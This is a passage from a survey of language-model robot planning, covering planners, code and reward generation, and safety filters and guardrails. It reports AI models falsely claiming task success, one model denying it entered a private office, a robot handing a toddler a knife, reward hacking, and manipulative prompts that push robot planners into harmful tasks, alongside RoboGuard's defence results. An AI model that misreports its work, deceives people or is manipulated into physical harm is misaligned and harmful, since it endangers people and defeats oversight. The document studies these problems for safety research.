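Using GPT-4o, the system completed 95% of tasks with a few independent parts, 84% of tasks with six or more dependent parts, and 60% of deliberately vague requests. The best earlier method, which also combined a language model with a planner, scored 93%, 77% and 45% in the same categories. GPT-4o writing the actions directly scored 32%, 0% and 0%. Vague requests were still the hardest, as expected, because a planner can't supply a missing goal.

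Here the language models also write the domain file, so the guarantee depends on their rules being correct. Kawabe and Takano's example pickup action doesn't require an empty gripper, so a plan in which a one-handed robot picks up two objects in a row would count as valid.

Classical planners usually assume that actions have their intended results. *Anticipate, Adapt, Act* (Dash, Kaura and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a probabilistic planner, which looks for the actions with the highest expected reward, for a robot that helps a person in a simulated kitchen. Suppose a person carrying a glass has a 30% chance of dropping it. The robot gets a penalty of 50 points if the glass breaks, and 5 points for the effort of carrying it itself. Leaving the glass to the person has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 50 = 15 points, so the robot should carry it. If the chance of a drop is only 5%, the expected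 penalty is 2.5 points and the robot should leave the glass to the person.

A language model predicts which tasks the person will want next, and the planner plans the current task and the next one together. Dash and colleagues also reward the robot for fetching a mop before somebody picks up something fragile. Their system completed 85% of tasks on average, compared with 57% for the planner without the model of the person and 20% for a language model alone. Only the full system had information about the person's likely mistakes, which may explain much of its advantage. The robot has been tested only with a simulated person.

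### Do current models need the help?

The designers of the 2023 systems assumed that language models were bad at planning, which was true of GPT-4. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, show how much this has changed. They wrote 360 new problems in PDDL, some needing hundreds of steps, and checked every answer with a program that verifies plans. They also replaced all the names with random strings to test how much the models relied on familiar words.

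| Planner | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 205 | 152 |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

Gemini matched Scorpion Maidu, a very strong planner that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Gemini did better than all the classical planners on planning problems about painting floor tiles, but worse on puzzles that involve pushing boxes.

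The models did receive a complete and correct description of each problem, which a robot in a kitchen doesn't have. Gemini also failed to solve 115 of the 360 problems, and without the verifying program nobody would know in advance which plans were bad. Verifying a plan is much easier than searching for one, since the program only has to check each step's preconditions in order. A robot with a strong language model may therefore need a plan checker more than it needs a classical planner.

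Spatial planning is still difficult for the models. On *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark of topological reasoning (roughly, how the parts of a space connect), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.8% on the planning tasks. On the easy level it scored 81.9%, compared with 99.9% for people.

Asking the language model for a plan first doesn't necessarily help. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), which tests general-purpose models that control a robot directly, an extra call to split the task into subtasks took more time and didn't improve results, probably because it added no information. A value function contains some information about the arm's reach, and a domain file lists the preconditions, so checks against them can catch errors that another call to a language model would miss.

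### The cost of looking ahead

SayCan's tabletop version has 53 options at each step, which makes about 62 trillion possible eight-step sequences. No robot can test them all, so every method here narrows the search, and most are still slow. Text2Motion needs 2 to 10 seconds for each call to the language model, plus time to optimise the parameters. SayCanPay takes about 35 seconds to plan with three sequences and 17 seconds with one.

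The formal planners can take longer. Liu and colleagues stopped each search after 200 seconds, so their planner found a correct recipe for every cocktail but the shortest recipe for only 20%. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 90 minutes. Kawabe and Takano's system averaged 173 seconds per task. Without the prompt editing it took 32 seconds, but overall success fell from 84% to 47%. A three-minute wait is tolerable before tidying a room but less so when a spilled drink is spreading across the table, and the room may change while the robot plans.

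People also have to write more by hand. LLM+P needs a domain file written by an expert, AutoTAMP needs a map with the shape of every room, and Text2Motion needs a program to test each condition that can appear in a goal, such as one object being under another. Dash and colleagues wrote rewards for collecting ingredients, for using appliances and for keeping a mop nearby. Ahn and colleagues had hoped that a language model would spare people much of this work.

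## What can the language model pass down besides the name of a skill?

Suppose the robot is holding a cup and someone tells it, "Put the cup down gently, a little to the left." The closest skill on a list like SayCan's is "put down the cup". The language model can't pass on "gently" or "a little to the left", so the controller lowers the cup at its usual speed, wherever the arm is.

Engineers could add a separate skill to the list for each variation. With three speeds, eight directions and three distances, "put down" would need 3 × 8 × 3 = 72 versions, or 1,080 across the 15 kinds of object in SayCan's kitchen. The language model would have to score them all before each step. The alternative is to let the model write its own instructions that include numbers.

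### A short program

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, had a language model write a small Python program for each request. The model was Codex, which OpenAI had trained to write code. Its prompt names the functions it can use, such as one that finds an object and one that moves the gripper, and gives examples of requests with matching programs. The new request goes at the end as a comment, and the model continues with code. For the cup, it might write:

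```
# put the cup down gently, a little to the left.
x, y, z = gripper_position()
y = y + 0.05
move_gripper(x, y, z, speed=0.10)
while not touching_surface():
    z = z - 0.005
    move_gripper(x, y, z, speed=0.02)
open_gripper()
```

In this made-up program, distances are in metres and y increases towards the left. The program translates "a little" as 5 centimetres and "gently" as 2 centimetres per second. The gripper moves sideways, goes down half a centimetre at a time until the cup touches something, and then opens. The controller still handles inverse kinematics and motor control.

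The model has to estimate the numbers from its training text and the examples in the prompt. One of Liang and colleagues' examples translated "toward the left" into moving a bowl by 0.3. When asked to move a block "a bit to the right", the model output 0.1.

A program can also react to events without calling the language model again. The loop above checks for contact after every small movement, and a similar loop can drive a robot sideways until its camera detects an apple. SayCan cannot make a skill stop on a condition given in the request.

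If a program calls a function that doesn't exist, the software prompts the model to write it, then repeats the process for any missing functions inside the new one. On 37 robotics programming problems, the largest Codex model solved 95% this way and 81% when it had to write each program as one piece.

Liang and colleagues also compared three ways of controlling a simulated arm that worked with blocks and bowls. These included CLIPort, the learned policy from SayCan's tabletop version, which they trained on 30,000 demonstrations, and a language model that planned in ordinary words.

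| Requests | CLIPort | Plans in words | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several steps, familiar | 79% | 86% | 97% |
| Precise positions, familiar | 97% | Not possible | 89% |
| Several steps, new | 0% | 64% | 80% |
| Precise positions, new | 0% | Not possible | 62% |

When requests resembled its training, CLIPort was better at placing objects precisely, but it failed completely on new requests. Plans in words couldn't express a request such as arranging blocks in a diagonal line. Liang and colleagues also ran programs on real robots, including one in a kitchen, but didn't measure success rates there.

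The planner could specify more of the motion by writing programs, but this method has no affordance score. It assumes that every request is feasible, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell in advance whether a program will be correct.

### A goal for an optimiser

People often describe the result they want and leave the motion open. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, had GPT-4 translate requests into a reward, a number that is higher when the robot is closer to doing what the person wants:

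R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ × nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Here s is the state of the robot and its surroundings, and a is an action. Each r measures the gap between a quantity, such as the cup's height, and its desired value ψ. The function n turns that gap into a penalty that is smallest when the gap is zero, and w is the penalty's weight. The language model chooses the desired values and weights for a set of terms that people wrote beforehand.

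For the cup, "a little to the left" sets the desired position, and "gently" could raise the weight on speed. Suppose the penalty at one moment is 100d² + wv², where d is the cup's distance from its target in metres and v is its speed in metres per second. The controller is comparing two motions:

| Motion | Distance d | Speed v | Penalty if w = 0.5 | Penalty if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.165 | 0.29 |
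| Slow | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.255 | 0.26 |

At the lower weight the fast motion wins, and doubling the weight makes the slow one win.

A model predictive controller chooses the motion. In each round of its loop, it simulates different sequences of actions, adds up the reward for each, and sends the robot only the first action of the best sequence before measuring again. If someone bumps the arm, the next round starts from the arm's new position. The language model isn't part of this loop, so its slowness doesn't delay the controller.

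GPT-4 first filled in a template that describes the motion in words, then turned that description into code that sets the reward. When it skipped the description, its code for a request such as opening a drawer would reward an open drawer but often leave out a reward for moving the hand to the handle, so the controller had little to guide it there.

The tests used 17 simulated tasks. Nine were for a four-legged robot, such as lifting a paw or standing on two feet, and eight were for an arm with a many-jointed hand, such as turning on a tap. The method reliably completed 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a version of Code as Policies that called ready-made skills.

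It is hard to tell how much of that gap comes from using rewards, because the baseline had so few skills. Its hand skills were moving the palm to a position, opening all the fingers and closing them all, which are poorly suited to turning a tap. The result does show that the baseline performs poorly when a task falls outside its list of skills, which is the problem Yu and colleagues wanted to solve.

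Their controller also had an accurate simulation of everything the robot touched. On a real arm, they had to estimate each object's position and size from camera images, and they added a reward term for steady motion because the hardware could not perform the simulated movements. The arm pushed and grasped objects, but they give no success rates.

The reward also couldn't change over time. "Put the cup down, then let go" would need one reward for lowering the cup and another for releasing it. Users could instead send instructions one after another, as they did to get an apple into a drawer.

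### A map of where to go

If there is a vase beside the cup, the robot also needs to know what to avoid. *VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang et al., 2023) had GPT-4 write code that fills in maps of the space around the robot. Each map is a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 cells, so if it covered one metre in each direction, each cell would be one centimetre wide.

For the cup, the code would use an object detector to locate the vase. It would then put high values at a spot on the counter in one map and mark the area around the vase in another. Other maps can set the gripper's speed, its orientation, and where it opens or closes. "Gently" would become a low speed in the cells just above the counter.

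The software smooths the maps so that cells near the target also get some value. It then doubles the target values and subtracts the avoidance values. Suppose one cell scores 0.9 for closeness to the target but 0.8 for danger because it is next to the vase. Its total is 2 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.0. A cell farther from both might score 0.7 for closeness and 0 for danger, for a total of 1.4, so the gripper goes around the vase.

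A motion planner finds a path through the high-scoring cells, and the robot moves to the first point on it. The planner makes a new path from the latest camera data five times a second. The code stays the same during each part of the task, so the language model doesn't need to run again when somebody moves the vase.

Huang and colleagues tested a real arm on five tasks, ten times each. In some runs they interfered, for example by moving the target or reopening a drawer the robot had just closed.

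| Task | Program with simple functions | Program, with interference | VoxPoser | VoxPoser, with interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move while avoiding something | 0/10 | 0/10 | 9/10 | 8/10 |
| Set the table | 7/10 | 0/10 | 9/10 | 7/10 |
| Close a drawer | 0/10 | 0/10 | 10/10 | 7/10 |
| Open a bottle | 5/10 | 0/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |
| Sweep up trash | 0/10 | 0/10 | 9/10 | 8/10 |
| All tasks | 24% | 0% | 88% | 70% |

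The comparison program was again a version of Code as Policies with a short list of functions, such as moving to a position and opening the gripper. The maps helped the robot avoid obstacles, and frequent replanning presumably explains most of the advantage when people interfered.

Most of VoxPoser's failures on the real arm came from perception. VoxPoser also struggled with motions that depend on how an object resists. In simulation, it succeeded with 7% of doors and 18% of fridges. These rates rose to 88% and 92% after the robot practiced for less than three minutes, trying variations on VoxPoser's paths and learning how the objects moved.

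### What can go wrong with each form

The language model writes code in all three methods, but only Code as Policies uses that code to command the motions directly. The other two use it to set up a problem that a controller solves.

| Passed down | What it can express | Checks before the robot moves | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill name | One action from a list | The action is on the list | "Gently" and "left" get lost |
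| Program | Distances, speeds, order, conditions | The functions exist and the arm can reach the positions | Wrong number, unit or axis |
| Reward | Desired results and their importance | The terms are allowed and the simulated motion looks right | A motion that scores well without doing the job |
| Map | Where to go, what to avoid, how fast | A person can look at the map | An object in the wrong place |

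(PDDL and temporal logic can express the order and timing of steps, but they don't usually describe how to lower a cup. The robot model Helix passes down a learned signal, which people can't read the way they read a program.)

Invented functions are probably the least dangerous error, because software can find them before the robot moves. Calling the wrong function, or the right one with a bad argument, is harder to catch because the code can run without an error message. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), which sorts faults in ordinary software, counts 36 cases of the wrong function and 32 of the right function with wrong parameters.

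Axes are easy to confuse. In Liang and colleagues' examples, "right" means adding to x for blocks on a table but adding to y for a moving robot. Each is correct for its own robot, but a program copied from one to the other would move the blocks or the robot in the wrong direction.

Some mistakes with units are harmless. If the model writes 5 instead of 0.05, the cup's target is five metres away and the arm can't reach it, so a motion planner would reject the command. But if the model writes 0.5, the arm may well reach the target, which could be past the edge of the counter.

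Before running a program, Liang and colleagues' software checks that the program imports nothing and doesn't use certain Python commands that run other code. This protects the computer, but the program can still make the robot drop a cup.

A reward can produce the wrong behavior even if the controller works perfectly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. For example, if the penalty for speed is too high, a controller meant to put a cup down gently will earn the most reward by holding it still in the air. A person watching the simulation would notice and could ask for a different penalty weight. Yu and colleagues used four rounds of this kind of correction to teach the four-legged robot to moonwalk.

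VoxPoser's planner uses the map to plan only the gripper's path, so the arm's elbow might hit a vase that the gripper avoids.

### Writing the whole program: Project Fetch

By 2026, language models could write much more of a robot's software than a few lines per request. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 experiment in which eight Anthropic researchers with little robotics experience tried to make robot dogs fetch beach balls. Only four of the eight could use Claude.

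The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors, where the other team eventually needed a hint from the organisers.

Some of the errors were the kind discussed above. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, but the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off. Anthropic attributes this mistake to human arithmetic. The same team nearly finished a program for tracking the robot's position, but its coordinates were flipped. The team also trained its detector to find a green ball, but at first the detector didn't work on green artificial grass.

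Before that experiment, Anthropic had checked whether its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, could do the tasks alone. The model got stuck connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports three new trials with Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt and approved commands, but didn't help with the programming.

The model had to connect to the video camera and the lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), write a program that let a person steer the robot, track the robot's position, and detect the ball. It also had to write a program to fetch the ball without anyone steering.

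| | Four tasks both human teams finished | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

The model was about 19 times as fast as the faster human team. Only the team with Claude had finished ball detection. With that task included, the model took 12 minutes and the team took 264, so the model was about 22 times as fast. There were only three trials, but the times varied little except in ball detection, where the model chose an outdated method and had to work around it.

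It still couldn't fetch the ball. The robot got behind the ball and knocked it towards the starting point, but with too little control to bring it back. The human teams' programs had also failed at this, although people steering by hand could do it. When they saw the ball drift off course, they worked out how that related to their last command and adjusted the next one.

Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably manage it with more time and supporting software. A researcher with more robotics experience did write a program that worked. But none of the tasks involved writing a low-level controller to move the robot's joints. The experiment therefore shows that a model can quickly connect to an unfamiliar robot and program it through its existing controls. That work was a large part of what used to make such projects slow.

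### How much have people already written?

A program that calls `pick_up("cup")` is easy to write because someone else has already worked out how the robot picks up a cup. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such ready-made functions matter by giving 12 language models the same seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and wiping up a spill, with different sets of functions. Some sets had functions for whole actions, while others had only basic parts, such as a tool for outlining objects in an image and a solver for inverse kinematics.

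The models' success rates fell as Fu and colleagues removed the ready-made functions. With only basic functions and one attempt at writing the program, no model matched the human-written programs, which succeeded 88.5% of the time. That was a demanding standard, since seven of the researchers had written those programs and could debug them as they went.

The ready-made functions also limited what a program could do. Only programs built from basic parts could, for example, try another way to find an object when the first one failed. SayCan's short list of skills involves the same trade-off.

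The models did better when they could see error messages and revise their programs. Adding camera images directly made the results worse than text alone, but having a separate vision-language model describe what had changed improved them. Fu and colleagues then built a system that also compared several candidate programs and reused functions from earlier successes. Using only basic functions, it matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks.

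The models in that test are about a year old, and newer ones seem to handle images better. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave models camera images but no object detector, depth sensor or ready-made grasps. The models had to pick points in the images, work out where to grip, and write code for a simulated two-armed robot. The interface rejected motions that its planner couldn't carry out and stopped the arm if it stalled.

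On 25 tasks with three attempts each, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 73% of the time, Claude Opus 5 49% and the weakest model 3%. Most of the weaker models' failures happened before the arm reached the right place. GPT-6 Astra usually got the arm there, and 12 of its 20 failures happened later, when it had to grasp the object, place it accurately or keep it in place.

A program can run exactly as written and still leave the task undone, so the model also has to judge the result. GPT-6 Astra wrongly reported success in three of its 20 failed attempts, and Claude Opus 5 in 13 of 38. (These scores shouldn't be ranked against those from other benchmarks. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, finds that the same model's success on the same tasks changes with its view of the scene, its functions and its chances to retry.)

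### How much to pass down at once

A long program lets the robot move without waiting for the language model, but the model has to anticipate everything that might go wrong. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this tradeoff with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on five simulated tasks, including pouring, folding clothes and stacking blocks.

In one condition, the model inspected the scene and wrote a complete program, which could choose between actions depending on what each function returned. In the other, the model called one function at a time and used each result to choose the next step. Both conditions used the same functions. The model succeeded in 12 of 50 runs when it wrote complete programs and in 28 of 50 when it chose each step after seeing the last result. Half of that difference came from one task, swapping blocks. Without that task, the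 model succeeded in 11 of 40 runs with complete programs and 19 of 40 with step-by-step calls.

Models also did worse when they passed down too little at once. When four models chose every gripper position, they succeeded in 18% of runs. When they could call functions that carried out a whole motion, such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, they succeeded in 53%. Three of the four also finished sooner with the functions, in part because they spent less time deciding between motions.

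This is close to SayCan's arrangement, in which the robot finishes one skill before the model chooses another. But Ge and colleagues' functions take details such as where to grip and where to let go, so the model can pass down "a little to the left". Another language model wrote the functions, with some guidance from people. It revised the pick-and-place function seven times before using it to fold clothes, and Ge and colleagues didn't count the time the revisions took.

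## Can the lower layer keep a bad plan from doing harm?

The lower layer can stop a robot from running into a toddler, but not from driving over slowly and handing the toddler a knife, unless somebody has foreseen that danger and written a rule against it. Such rules matter more now that planners can write whole programs instead of choosing skills from a list.

### Collisions and knives

Physical harm comes from collisions, squeezing and falls, which depend on quantities a robot can measure, such as distance, speed, force and tilt. Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI* describes a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger in 2022, when the child didn't move his hand away before the robot made its move. During Anthropic's first Project Fetch, a robot dog nearly caused similar harm, and an organiser had to switch it off.

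Other harm depends on the context of an action. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls avoiding such harm semantic safety. Its examples include not putting a soft toy on a hot stove and not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. The arm may move in exactly the same way when it safely serves peanuts to someone without the allergy.

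SayCan's affordance score doesn't help here, because it estimates only whether a skill will succeed. It can even make things worse. Suppose a parent says, "Bring my daughter something to stir with." A spoon is stuck behind the kettle and a knife lies in the open. With illustrative numbers:

| Skill | Language score | Affordance score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the spoon | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
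| Pick up the knife | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.038 |

The language model strongly prefers the spoon, but the knife wins because it is easier to pick up.

Some cases fall in between. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes a hypothetical care home with humanoid robots in 2036, where a resident asks for a bath that is "nice and toasty". A controller can easily enforce a maximum water temperature, but the right maximum depends on what the water is for, since water suitable for washing dishes can scald a person. An engineer who foresees the bath can set a safe maximum for bathwater in advance.

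### A speed limit that depends on distance

A safety filter sits between the planner and the motors, and alters or blocks any command that would break a stated limit. One common design uses a control barrier function, written h. Its value is positive while the robot is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The filter permits only commands that satisfy this condition:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

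The left side is the rate of change of h. The engineer chooses γ, a positive number that sets how quickly the robot may approach the limit. As h approaches zero, so does the rate at which it may fall.

Take a gripper that moves straight towards a person who is standing still. Let d be the distance between them, d_min the smallest distance allowed, and v the speed of approach. Then h = d − d_min. Because the gap closes at speed v, dh/dt = −v. Putting both into the condition gives −v ≥ −γ(d − d_min), which is the same as:

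v ≤ γ(d − d_min)

With γ = 1 per second and a minimum distance of 0.2 metres, the limits are:

| Distance to the person | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0 |

If the planner commands a speed of 0.8 metres per second at a distance of half a metre, the filter reduces it to 0.3, but it leaves a command of 0.2 unchanged.

A gripper that always descends at the highest permitted speed never reaches the minimum height. Its distance above that height shrinks in proportion to e^(−γt), so with γ at 1 per second, 30 centimetres become 11 after one second and 1.5 after three.

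Real arms move in three dimensions, so the filter searches for the command closest to the planner's that still satisfies the condition. Sideways motion past the person doesn't shorten the distance at that moment, so the filter doesn't change it. The filter's calculation doesn't depend on why the planner chose the motion, so the same speed limit applies whether the plan is foolish or sensible.

### What can make the limit fail

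The calculation depends on an accurate measurement of d. If the sensor overestimates distance by 10 centimetres, the gripper stops 10 centimetres from the person instead of 20. An engineer who knows the size of the error can add it to d_min, but this margin doesn't help if the software fails to recognise the child's hand on the chessboard as part of a person.

It also matters where the software measures distance from. If it measures from the tip of the gripper, and the gripper is holding a 20-centimetre knife that points forwards, the blade touches the person just as the filter stops the arm. To prevent this, the filter would need the shape of whatever the robot is carrying.

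The speed limit also has to account for people moving. If somebody walks towards the gripper at 0.5 metres per second, the gap closes at v + 0.5, so the limit at half a metre becomes v ≤ 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The gripper has to back away at at least 0.2 metres per second, which it can't do if there is a wall behind it.

The robot must also be able to brake as hard as the formula requires, which at the highest permitted speed is γ²(d − d_min). If the gripper is 30 centimetres beyond the minimum distance and γ = 1, it needs to brake at only 0.3 metres per second squared. With γ = 5, it may approach at 1.5 metres per second but must then brake at 7.5 metres per second squared, which may be more than a loaded arm can manage.

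Stopping also has to be safe. A wheeled robot can stand still, but a humanoid that freezes in mid-step may fall on the person it was avoiding. If an arm stops while tilting a pan of hot oil, the oil keeps pouring.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) lists control barrier functions among the traditional tools of robot safety and notes that such tools often need precise limits and known surroundings.

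### Limits in the safety standards

ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, offers two main ways to let people work near a moving arm. In one, the robot keeps a protective distance that depends on how fast the person and the robot move and how long the robot takes to stop. If a robot needs half a second to react and stop, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 80 centimetres in that time, so a minimum distance of 20 centimetres would be far too small.

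The other way is to limit the force and pressure of any contact. ISO/TS 15066, an earlier technical specification that the 2025 edition absorbed, sets limits for different parts of the body. For an arm pressing steadily against someone, the limit is 140 newtons on the chest, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and 65 newtons on the face. The standard also limits an arm to 0.25 metres per second when a person is steering it with hand controls at reduced speed.

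Suppose a light, slow arm that meets the force limits carries a knife towards a toddler at 0.3 metres per second. It slows as it gets near, holds out the handle and lets go when the toddler takes it. The arm passes every test of speed and force because it hasn't hit or pressed on anyone.

A human safety assessor would probably have noticed the knife. The standard requires a risk assessment of the whole installation, including tools and workpieces with sharp edges. A factory can do this before an arm starts work because the arm handles the same few things every day, but nobody can do it for every object a household robot might pick up and every person who might be in the room.

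### Rules that block a step

Another approach is to check the plan's steps against written rules, as *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) does for a planner based partly on SayCan. A person writes the rules in English, and a language model translates each one into linear temporal logic, which is related to the logic AutoTAMP uses for deadlines. An expert then reads the formulas and corrects any mistakes.

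A rule for the kitchen might be never to hold a knife near the toddler:

G ¬(holding(knife) ∧ near(toddler))

G without a time interval means "always", and ¬ means "not". The software joins all the rules with "and", then converts them into an automaton, a diagram of states and the moves between them. Before each step, it works out which facts the step would change and follows the matching move. If the robot is holding the knife and the planner proposes driving to the toddler, the matching move leads to a forbidden state, so the software blocks the step.

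A language model then writes a short explanation of which rule the step would break. The explanation goes into the planner's prompt, and the planner chooses again. Without the explanation, the planner would probably propose much the same step, because its prompt would be the same.

The automaton can also prevent the planner from ending a plan too early. With the rule "You must close the fridge if you have ever opened it", the planner can't finish while the fridge is open. A check like this would have prevented some of SayCan's premature endings, but only where someone had written a rule about the unfinished job.

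Yang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 on simulated household tasks, with one to five rules per task:

| Planner | Kept the rules | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 30% | 94% |
| Rules in the prompt, worded by experts | 62% | 96% |
| Safety Chip, translations unchecked | 94% | 88% |
| Safety Chip, translations checked | 100% | 98% |

The Safety Chip experiments also included two tasks on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in a room with 23 objects and landmarks, this time with up to ten rules. The planner with the rules in its prompt followed them in 34% of runs, compared with 55% for a version of Code as Policies and 100% for the Safety Chip. With more than five rules, the prompted planner's rate fell to zero.

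A program that blocks every forbidden step should score 100% under the conditions of this test. Yang and colleagues assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures, and in the simulation the software read the true state of every object from the simulator. The robot's 98% task completion rate is more informative, because it shows that blocking steps didn't stop the robot from doing its job. When the rules contradicted the task, the Safety Chip stopped, while the other two planners continued and broke the rules.

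GPT-4 is also an old model now, and newer ones can probably keep track of ten rules in a prompt much better. The experiment tested obedience to rules of any kind, and many of them had little to do with danger. One required the robot to turn on the coffee machine before picking up a book.

The expert's check is important because logic requires distinctions that most people never have to make in ordinary speech. "Don't pick up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge" can be translated as ¬grabbed(pie) U in(fish, fridge), where U means "until". Under the usual definition of U, the fish must eventually go into the fridge, so a robot that leaves both the pie and the fish alone breaks the rule. The weaker operator W drops that requirement.

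Even a correct rule covers only the robot's own actions. If the toddler runs into the kitchen while the robot is chopping carrots, the rule about the knife is broken, but the robot has taken no step that the software could have blocked. The robot then needs a safe reaction, such as holding still or putting the knife out of reach.

### Fitting general rules to the room

RoboGuard, built by Ravichandran and colleagues, starts from general rules. Writing a separate rule for every knife, stove and allergy would bring back the work that language models were supposed to spare people. In the team's tests, the three rules were to respect privacy, not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

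RoboGuard uses two language models, the robot's ordinary planner and a second model that never receives the user's request. The second model gets the general rules, a description of the robot's functions, and a map that lists the places the robot can reach and the objects and people in them. It goes through the rules in turn and writes formulas that apply them to this place. If the map shows a person in region 3, for example, it might write G ¬goto(region_3) to prevent a collision.

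An ordinary program then runs the planner's steps through an automaton built from those formulas. If the plan satisfies them, the robot carries it out; otherwise, the program discards the plan and gives the robot the safety formulas to follow instead. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposed. The proof doesn't cover whether the formulas, which a language model wrote, are the right ones.

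People can also manipulate a planner deliberately, so Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond alignment* that robots need layered guardrails that take account of context. RoboGuard's main test included manipulative requests. With GPT-4o as the planner, it used 70 wordings of seven harmful tasks, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto a bystander, in simulations of three kinds of place.

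| Request | Carried out without RoboGuard | Carried out with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe job | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful job, asked plainly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful job, manipulation prepared without access to RoboGuard | 92.3% | 2.3% |

When the manipulation was tailored to RoboGuard, between 2.5% and 5.2% of the harmful jobs got through, depending on how much the attacker knew about the system. In tests of 35 harmful requests on a real wheeled robot, manipulation prepared in advance worked every time without RoboGuard and never with it. In one set of simulated tests, 4.3% of the harmful plans got through when the guarding model reasoned step by step before writing the formulas, compared with 12.8% when it did not.

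Most failures came from missing formulas. In some runs, for instance, the guarding model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. The knife would be a similar problem, because "don't harm anyone" protects the toddler only if the model recognises that the knife could hurt the child.

The map also has to be accurate. In one of the real trials, the robot was told to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard wrote no rules and let the robot explore, then added a rule once the robot had found the person. That is reasonable behaviour, but if the robot's software had labelled the person as a coat stand, RoboGuard would never have added the rule. Ravichandran and colleagues also note that this kind of logic may be a poor fit where the danger comes from the physics of the motion. Those cases still require a speed limit near people.

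### What do people count as harmful?

Until recently, nobody could give a robot a rule like "don't harm anyone". Sermanet and colleagues recall that in 2009 roboticists said they couldn't build in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" A language model can now accept such a rule in plain English, but it may not apply the rule as people would. Sermanet and colleagues made the ASIMOV benchmark at Google DeepMind to measure whether it does.

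To avoid staging thousands of accidents with a real robot, the researchers started with ordinary pictures from robots and from people wearing cameras. A vision-language model suggested a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The vision-language model then wrote several settings for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each.

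Whether an action is appropriate can depend on the setting. Picking up a chainsaw to cut the leg off a table may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler clearing away dinner. Another part of the benchmark uses text based on hospital injury reports. In one example, a man slicing carrots on a mandoline is told to forget the guard.

The full collection has about 2.9 million instructions, nearly all of them training data without human labels. The test set has 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels.

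Sermanet and colleagues also had models write "constitutions", lists of rules in plain English that go into the robot's prompt. Software then amended the rules by looking for cases where they gave bad results. Amending raised one constitution's agreement with people from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best constitution reached 84.3%, better than the human-written ones or no constitution.

That still leaves a disagreement in about one case in six. Some of those cases are matters of taste, because the benchmark tests for undesirable instructions, a broader category than instructions that would injure someone. The models also date from early 2025 or before. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene* (2025), a later Google DeepMind benchmark, also trains models to reason in writing about the safety limits of a particular robot body.

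A constitution in the prompt can help a model recognise danger, but nothing forces the planner to follow it. The rules that Yang and colleagues put in GPT-4's prompt have the same weakness. RoboGuard seems to make better use of such a list by having one model interpret the rules and a program enforce them.

### The same models in text and in a robot

ASIMOV has a model judge an instruction, but a robot's planner usually isn't prompted to make that judgment. It receives a request and some camera images, and has to spot the danger while planning the task.

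*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, measured how much difference this makes. It tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios. Each model was given every scenario twice, once as a written hypothetical and once as the controller of a simulated robot.

The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but when they controlled the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had.

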